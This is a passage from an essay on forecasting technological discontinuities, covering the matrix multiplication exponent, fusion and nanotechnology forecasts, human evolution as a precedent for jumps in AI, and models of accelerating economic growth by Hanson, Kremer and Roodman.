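| Start of trend | If ω falls by a constant amount each year | If its distance from 2 falls by a constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 1,010 years | about 1,240 years |
| 1969 | about 16 years | about 29 years |

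Starting in 1990 is easier to defend, because the exponent ω had fallen about 170 times faster in the two decades before 1990 than afterwards. Most forecasters in 2025 would have extrapolated from the slow period and been wrong by a thousand years. But the step of 0.121 was smaller than two earlier ones, Strassen's of 0.193 and Arnold Schönhage's of 0.258 in 1981.

The jump also has little practical value. Rafael Pass, who turned the result into an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous, though lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the work for million-by-million matrices by a factor of about five if nothing else changed. Unlike the superconductors, the result did not begin a period of faster progress, since there is nothing left to improve on this measure.

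Many theorists believed that ω was 2, which is the lowest possible value because any method has to write down n² answers. At the pace of improvement since 1990, reaching 2 would have taken about 3,100 years. Anyone who expected mathematicians to prove that ω is 2 this century was therefore predicting a break, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Those who believed the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2 had weak reasons. "It's hard to distinguish scientific thinking from wishful thinking," Chris Umans of Caltech says in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), adding that he wanted the exponent to be 2 because that would be beautiful. Strassen thought 2 was out of reach. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in 2 but saw no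 strong argument either way. The believers were right that the record could still fall a long way, but wrong that it would end at 2.

Theorems about the existing methods were better grounds for prediction. Every improvement for about forty years had used one technique, the laser method. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) proved that the version behind the records of the time could never reach an exponent of 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) proved that a much broader class of methods, which start from the same mathematical objects as the record-holders, could not get below 2.16805.

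A forecaster could infer from these theorems that the technique had slowed progress, and that any large improvement would probably need a different one. Maier suggests that work stalled near 2.37 because the true value is not 2. The limits on the technique seem a better explanation, as 2.25 was still well below the record. But the theorems were no evidence that anyone would find a better technique, and they were just as consistent with another century of tiny improvements.

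The field's history gave a rough base rate. Zadeh's list contains three steps of more than 0.1 before 2026, published in 1969, 1981 and 1990. Three in 57 years is about a 5% chance each year, or 42% over ten years. But at that rate, a gap of 36 years would occur only about 14% of the time, so the true rate had probably fallen.

The remaining reason was that AI systems had become good at mathematics, which changed the inputs to the research. This alone would not have led to the right answer either. Dupont and colleagues applied Google's computing power and AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which AI models write and improve programs, to the old technique. They gained 0.00016, a little over a year's progress at the rate since 1990. Zadeh's paper, dated 6 October 2026, used the same technique and gained about two months' progress at that rate.

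OpenAI's proof starts instead with the multiplication of polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 multiplications by the school method. It takes only 19 if you evaluate each polynomial at 19 points, multiply the pairs of values and find the polynomial that passes through the results. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how the proof uses this. Multiplying a polynomial by a constant is the same as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant, which is the simplest case of matrix multiplication. The proof converts polynomial products that need few multiplications into many of these simple cases and combines them into large matrix products.

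Amanov and colleagues say the proof uses new ideas, but some of its parts are old. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, traces one key step to three existing tools. People could perhaps have found the proof years earlier. A specialist who had noticed the connection would have had excellent reason to predict the break, but would by then have been most of the way to the proof. MacIntyre made a similar point about predicting the wheel.

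### Predicted breaks that did not arrive

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion. If he meant fission, the forecast failed badly, since nuclear electricity has become more expensive.

The physics behind the hope was sound. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases a few million times as much energy as burning a kilogram of coal, which is also why the bomb was so powerful for its weight. But customers also pay for power stations and cables. If fuel was 30% of a household's bill, free fuel could cut the bill by at most 30%. A doubter could accept everything Strauss believed about uranium and still reject his forecast, because energy per kilogram was the wrong basis for predicting the price of electricity.

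Fusion is the main case of a threshold that people saw clearly but expected to reach much too soon. A fusion reactor has to release more energy than it takes to run. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. He had good grounds, because fusion powers the sun and hydrogen bombs had already worked. In 2022 an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but seventy years after Bhabha's prediction no fusion plant was supplying a grid.

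Eric Drexler's molecular assemblers are harder to judge. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described machines that would place molecules one at a time and so build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He expected people to build them within decades, with enormous effects on manufacturing, medicine and war, but nobody has built one.

Drexler's main evidence was that living cells already contain something similar to an assembler, the ribosome, which follows instructions to build proteins from smaller molecules. Molecular machinery is therefore possible. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler answered that ribosomes need no such fingers, and Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water and can make only certain materials. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that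 nobody could reliably predict what such systems could eventually do. A doubter could therefore accept the evidence from biology and still see no route from ribosomes to a general-purpose assembler.

### Comparing the grounds

Frisch and Peierls, the Wrights and Drexler all argued from physics that something new was possible. Frisch and Peierls and the Wrights also knew what remained to be done. In 1940 the main unsolved problem was separating uranium isotopes, and the American government went on to spend about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the whole bomb project. In 1903 the Wrights needed an engine and propellers for a glider that already flew. Drexler could describe a finished molecular assembler in some detail, but not how to make the first one, and no government paid for a programme on the scale of the bomb project.

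Fusion had large budgets and a definite goal for decades, so these advantages aren't enough either. The remaining steps turned out to be much harder than they looked in 1955. Separating uranium might have turned out the same way, and Bohr had sensible reasons to think it would.

Confident denials did no better in these cases. Rutherford, Newcomb, Bush and the physicists who believed in the 30-kelvin limit were all experts who treated what they knew at the time as a limit on what others would find. The theorems about the laser method held up because they applied only to specified methods. However, people remember expert denials mainly when they turn out to be wrong, and rarely mention the many physicists who correctly told inventors that their perpetual motion machines would not work.

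The superconductors and the matrix exponent show that a large break can come when hardly anyone has a good reason to expect it. So a forecaster who finds no specific reason to expect a break can't conclude that there won't be one, and has to rely on the base rate.

Six of the forecasts above had at least some independent support: the bomb, the Wrights' aeroplane, the Atlantic flight, cheap nuclear electricity, fusion power and assemblers. Three came true roughly when people expected. Even if these six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of such forecasts would run from 12% to 88%.

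These cases are not a random sample. People remember successful forecasts better than failed ones, just as they tended to suggest memorable breaks to AI Impacts, so the real success rate could be far lower. It could also be higher, because some successful forecasts later seem so obvious that nobody records them as forecasts.

A fairer test would begin with forecasts instead of breaks. Researchers could draw forecasts at random from old patents, grant proposals and technical journals, and judge how well founded each one was before looking up what happened. Szilard's patent might turn up in such a sample, along with many others from the 1930s that led to nothing.

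## Human evolution, farming and industry as precedents

People who expect AI to transform the whole economy often cite larger precedents than bombs and superconductors. The usual ones are the evolution of humans from apes, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Change came far faster after each one. But there are only three, and researchers disagree about whether farming and industry broke an existing trend or continued it.

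### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky has long used human evolution as evidence that intelligence can jump. His argument runs roughly like this.

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about seven million years ago, and the genes and brains of the two species still differ little.
2. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.
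4. AI developers also change the design of minds, so one of their changes might have the same effect.

Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The earlier increase made little difference to the world, while the later one led to mathematics and spaceships.

The argument isn't circular, because someone who doubts that AI capabilities will jump can still accept what biologists know about apes. But the claim that human and chimpanzee brains differ little needs some care. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) cites fossil evidence that animals' brain size relative to their bodies doubled about every 50 million years. A human brain is roughly three times as large for its body as a chimpanzee's, a difference that would take nearly 80 million years to develop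 at that rate. The comparison is rough, since one line of apes need not follow the average for all animals, but it suggests that our ancestors' brains were changing unusually fast, perhaps because natural selection had begun to favour different traits.

Christiano replies that natural selection did little to favour chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales soar overnight, but only because it had neglected an obvious opportunity. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find such gains early.

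Yudkowsky answers that natural selection didn't select humans for advanced technology either. It favoured people who could chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other, and their brains turned out to be able to design nuclear power stations. Humans gained so many abilities from so few new genes, he argues, that the abilities must largely share the same machinery. He accepts that developers who aim for general ability will see a somewhat different curve. But in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* he notes that hominids got better at science very quickly, and writes that he doesn't find it intuitive that the lack of selection for science answers this point.

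Yudkowsky's point is good evidence that one change can bring many abilities at once. It is weaker evidence of a jump in AI, because developers may already have systems that do many of the same tasks by other means. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. This second claim could fail where developers can't measure the ability that matters. If they reward high test scores and neglect, say, learning on the job, they could miss a large and easy gain for years.

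It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from individual brains. AI Impacts suggests that it may come largely from group intelligence, through innovations such as language. People had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and a person who grew up alone would not invent much. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gain, human evolution is weaker evidence that a small change to a single mind can transform its abilities. AI systems learn from much of what people have written, so they have had part of this gain from the start. Many AI systems sharing discoveries might still produce a new gain of the same kind.

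### Converting evolutionary time into AI time

Even if AI did follow the same path, we would not know how quickly. Astral Codex Ten converts evolutionary time into AI research time, a comparison it calls "very very unlikely and forced". If evolutionary history began about 500 million years ago, the seven million years it took to get from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a human are 1.4% of it. AI research began around 1955, so AI would cover the same distance in 1.4% of the time since then, or about a year. That is too quick for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects to come first.

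The 500 million years start with the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animals first appear in the fossil record. Other starting points are just as easy to defend.

| Start of evolutionary history | Years ago | AI time corresponding to seven million years |
|---|---|---|
| First life | about 3.7 billion | 7 weeks |
| Cambrian animals | about 500 million | 1 year |
| First primates | about 65 million | nearly 8 years |

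The endpoint is equally uncertain. People developed most of their technology in the 12,000 years since farming began, which is about 15 hours of AI history on the Cambrian scale. AI's pace depends on researchers, money and computing power rather than on generations and mutations, as evolution's did. Nobody has a reason to think that a given share of one history matches the same share of the other, so we can't use the comparison to estimate whether a jump would take hours or years.

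### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history at least provides numbers. Hanson fitted a sequence of exponentials, which he calls growth modes, to estimates of world output over two million years. In his formula, each mode can replace the last sharply or gradually.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Became the larger part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | not comparable |
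| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson then asked how fast the economy would grow if a further mode brought a similar speed-up. Dividing 6.3 years by 246 gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. Treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode gave him a third estimate of 2.1 weeks. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow more within six years of the first noticeable change than it had in the previous two million years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

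The three estimates agree closely, but partly because of the formula. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fitted the data almost as well. That model splits the change to industry into two steps, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and gives a next doubling time of about 0.05 to 4 years.

He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World output grew 37-fold over that century, compared with the 35-fold growth predicted by the four-exponential model and the 22-fold growth predicted by the model Hanson preferred.

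The world economy has also never come close to doubling in 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he explained the gap by saying that the change to industry was still under way. But according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the economy has been moving away from the rate on which Hanson's forecast depends.

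### One accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained much of the same history without separate modes. He assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people instead of higher living standards. Together these imply that

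growth rate of population = c × population

where c is a constant. Whenever the population doubles, so does its growth rate, and the next doubling takes half as long. This is a feedback exponent of 2, and it produces the same kind of hyperbola as the 1960 forecast of infinite population in 2026.

Roodman fitted a related curve to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. In the median simulation, output becomes infinite in 2047. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman keeps that date and argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests.

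If one accelerating curve describes the past, a forecast of explosive growth just extends the trend, and anyone who expects growth to stay near 3% a year is predicting a change. That change may already have happened, since world output has grown more slowly since 1990 than Roodman's curve implies.

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson explains what can cause growth to accelerate. New ideas get harder to find, so growth stays steady only if the population keeps growing. Growth can accelerate when extra output leads to more people and more people produce more ideas. That loop has weakened in rich countries because parents have fewer children as incomes rise.

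AI could restore the loop if companies could use extra output to run more AI researchers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. A sceptic can check how far AI systems have come towards replacing labour this effectively.

### How good the ancient figures are

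Both accounts depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel traced some of these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an ancient acceleration, and he thought a single transition fitted the evidence at least as well.

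The acceleration in population growth before 1700 depends on the population estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's table, population grew by an average of 0.038% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.075% a year between AD 1 and 1700. If 300 million people were alive in AD 1, instead of the 170 million in the table, both averages would be about 0.04% and the acceleration would disappear. Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, thought it quite plausible that the estimate for AD 1 was off by a factor of two.

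Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because a series of three exponentials has more adjustable parameters and so should fit better even if it is wrong. Growth also clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data improve. That period doesn't settle the dispute, though, because a single transition lasting several centuries would also look like acceleration while it was happening.

He did accept an argument in principle for a break at the start of farming. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. If farming expands much faster than foraging, it has little effect on the total at first, but the total's growth rate rises towards farming's once farms supply a large share of the food.

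### Why the Industrial Revolution looks smooth on some charts

On a chart that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, British output over the centuries looks like a smooth exponential, with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution. One reason is that a large change in growth can build up through very small steps.

Suppose a country's growth rate rises evenly from 0.5% to 2% a year over 80 years, or by about 0.02 percentage points each year. Even in the last year, growth of 2% is only four years of progress at the original rate, so no single year contains a ten-year break. But output ends up about 1.8 times as high as the old trend implied, or 120 years ahead of it. A forecaster who extends the original trend for the whole period therefore misses a regime change, although updating the trend every few years would keep the forecasts close throughout.

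The choice of curve also matters. Hanson fitted separate growth modes to data drawn mainly from a series by the economist Brad DeLong, whose earliest estimates he replaced. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in DeLong's series rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, much as they would on a single accelerating curve. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution but leaves open whether it accelerated continuously or entered a new mode.

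Roodman tested his curve by fitting it to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870, using data up to 1820, and for 1913, using data up to 1870, and output was above the 90th percentile both times. If his model were right and the periods independent, the chance of these three results all being that high would be about one in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, even though his curve already allowed for acceleration.

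*Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of world output. It fits a single hyperbola to output from 1000 to 1955. The fit is close, but the curve is fitted partly to output from the industrial period and then used to judge that same period. Roodman's test is better because it uses only earlier data.

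### What someone in 1700 could have known

In his Slate Star Codex essay *1960*, Scott Alexander claims that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century. If so, an observer in 1700 could have predicted today's growth just by extending the accelerating trend.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The curve that best fits world population up to 1700 also accelerates towards infinity, but reaches it only in 3130. On that curve, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, a tenth of the actual number. Yakovenko finds that population growth switched to a much steeper curve around 1693, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the change in the 1680s. Yakovenko attributes the change to industry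 and fossil fuels, though coal mattered little to the world economy until the nineteenth century. New crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, probably explain some of the earlier growth.

An observer in 1700 would have had trouble noticing any change. By Kremer's figures, world population didn't grow between 1600 and 1650, and it rose by only 12% over the whole 17th century, compared with 48% over the 18th. In 1696 the English statistician Gregory King forecast that England's population would take about 600 years to double, reaching 11 million in 2300, but it reached that level around 1820.

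Hanson's approach would have predicted the size of the change better than its date. Suppose an observer in 1700 had his figures for hunting and farming. Another 246-fold speed-up would have implied an economy that doubled about every four years, which is too fast but much closer to modern growth than King's expectations were. However, if farming had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting, the next mode would have taken over around 3200.

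Observers before the industrial revolution also had some evidence about causes. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals and societies doubled roughly every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, while world output took about a century to double even at the end of that period. He suggests that a new growth mode may exist on a small scale long before it affects the whole economy, but says that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they are limited by the size of the rest of the economy. An observer who knew about the journals could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance of a new growth mode, but would have had little basis for calling it likely. AI forecasters have better evidence of this kind, since they can measure how much research AI systems already do.

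### Choosing which cases count

Astral Codex Ten calls trading analogies "reference class tennis". Christiano and Yudkowsky each favour cases that mostly support their own view. Christiano's include farming, the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, ships and world output, while Yudkowsky's include the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, human evolution, Bitcoin and AlphaGo.

Both sides can cite the Industrial Revolution. In the 2008 debate, Hanson used it as a precedent for gradual change because it took decades or centuries. But if it took about 150 years, that was only a sixth of the farming economy's doubling time. A change that took the same fraction of today's doubling time would last about three years.

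Choosing a precedent can beg the question, depending on the reason for the choice. If a forecaster classes AI with farming and industry because it will transform the growth rate, only someone who already expects that transformation has reason to agree. The argument is not circular if the reason is instead that AI can supply research labour, much as farming supplied more people to have ideas. It is also circular to compare AI only with ships and bridges on the assumption that nothing makes AI different. Yudkowsky complains in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that it is hard to distinguish arguments about how inputs relate to results from arguments that merely choose a class and put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

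Forecasters can limit this problem by defining the class before looking at the outcomes. A class called "economic revolutions" contains only changes that succeeded, so it can't show how often they happen. A fairer class might be inventions that people at the time expected to transform the economy. It would probably include electricity and computers, neither of which has its own growth mode in Hanson's preferred model. No one could have defined a class for human evolution in advance, because only a species that had already gone through it could discuss it.

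Forecasters also need a causal reason to think the cases are alike, such as the one in Christiano's account of farming. If the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it will add at least five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the total. Simply calling both cases revolutions gives doubters nothing to measure, but they can measure the automated part's size and growth rate.

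The measure also has to be fixed in advance. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that a defence of AlphaGo as continuous progress worked only for one rating scale, inside one company, over about four of the 54 years of computer Go research.

When several reference classes remain plausible, an honest forecaster reports the answer from each. This can reveal a lot of uncertainty, even when everyone accepts the same history.

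### What two transitions can support

If we accept Hanson's two economic transitions, to farming and to industry, our estimate of the chance of another within ten years depends on how we count the opportunities for one. The last row of the table assumes that output now doubles every 19 years.

| Way of counting | Frequency of transitions | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 2 million BC | 2 in about 2 million years | 0.001% |
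| Years since 10,000 BC | 2 in about 12,000 years | 0.17% |
| Doublings of world output | 2 in about 26 doublings | 4% |

Starting the count at 10,000 BC is suspicious because that date falls just before a transition. Counting doublings is easier to justify, since Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size, and economies now reach new sizes much faster than they used to. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval around the 4% estimate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. That calculation also assumes that transitions happen at random and at a constant rate per doubling, and two cases are too few to confirm this.

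Coefficient Giving describes a more cautious use of the same history, which it calls an "ignorance perspective". Even if we don't trust any particular model of long-run growth, we know that growth has increased a great deal in the past, so we should give some probability to its increasing again. This is a good reply to anyone who treats 3% growth as permanent, but it doesn't favour any particular decade or technology.

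As with the base rates for single technologies, a forecaster can adjust these estimates for evidence about AI. Evidence that multiplied the odds by five would raise a chance of 4% to about 17%, and one of 0.17% to about 0.8%. Evidence of that strength would change the forecast less than the choice between counting years and counting doublings.
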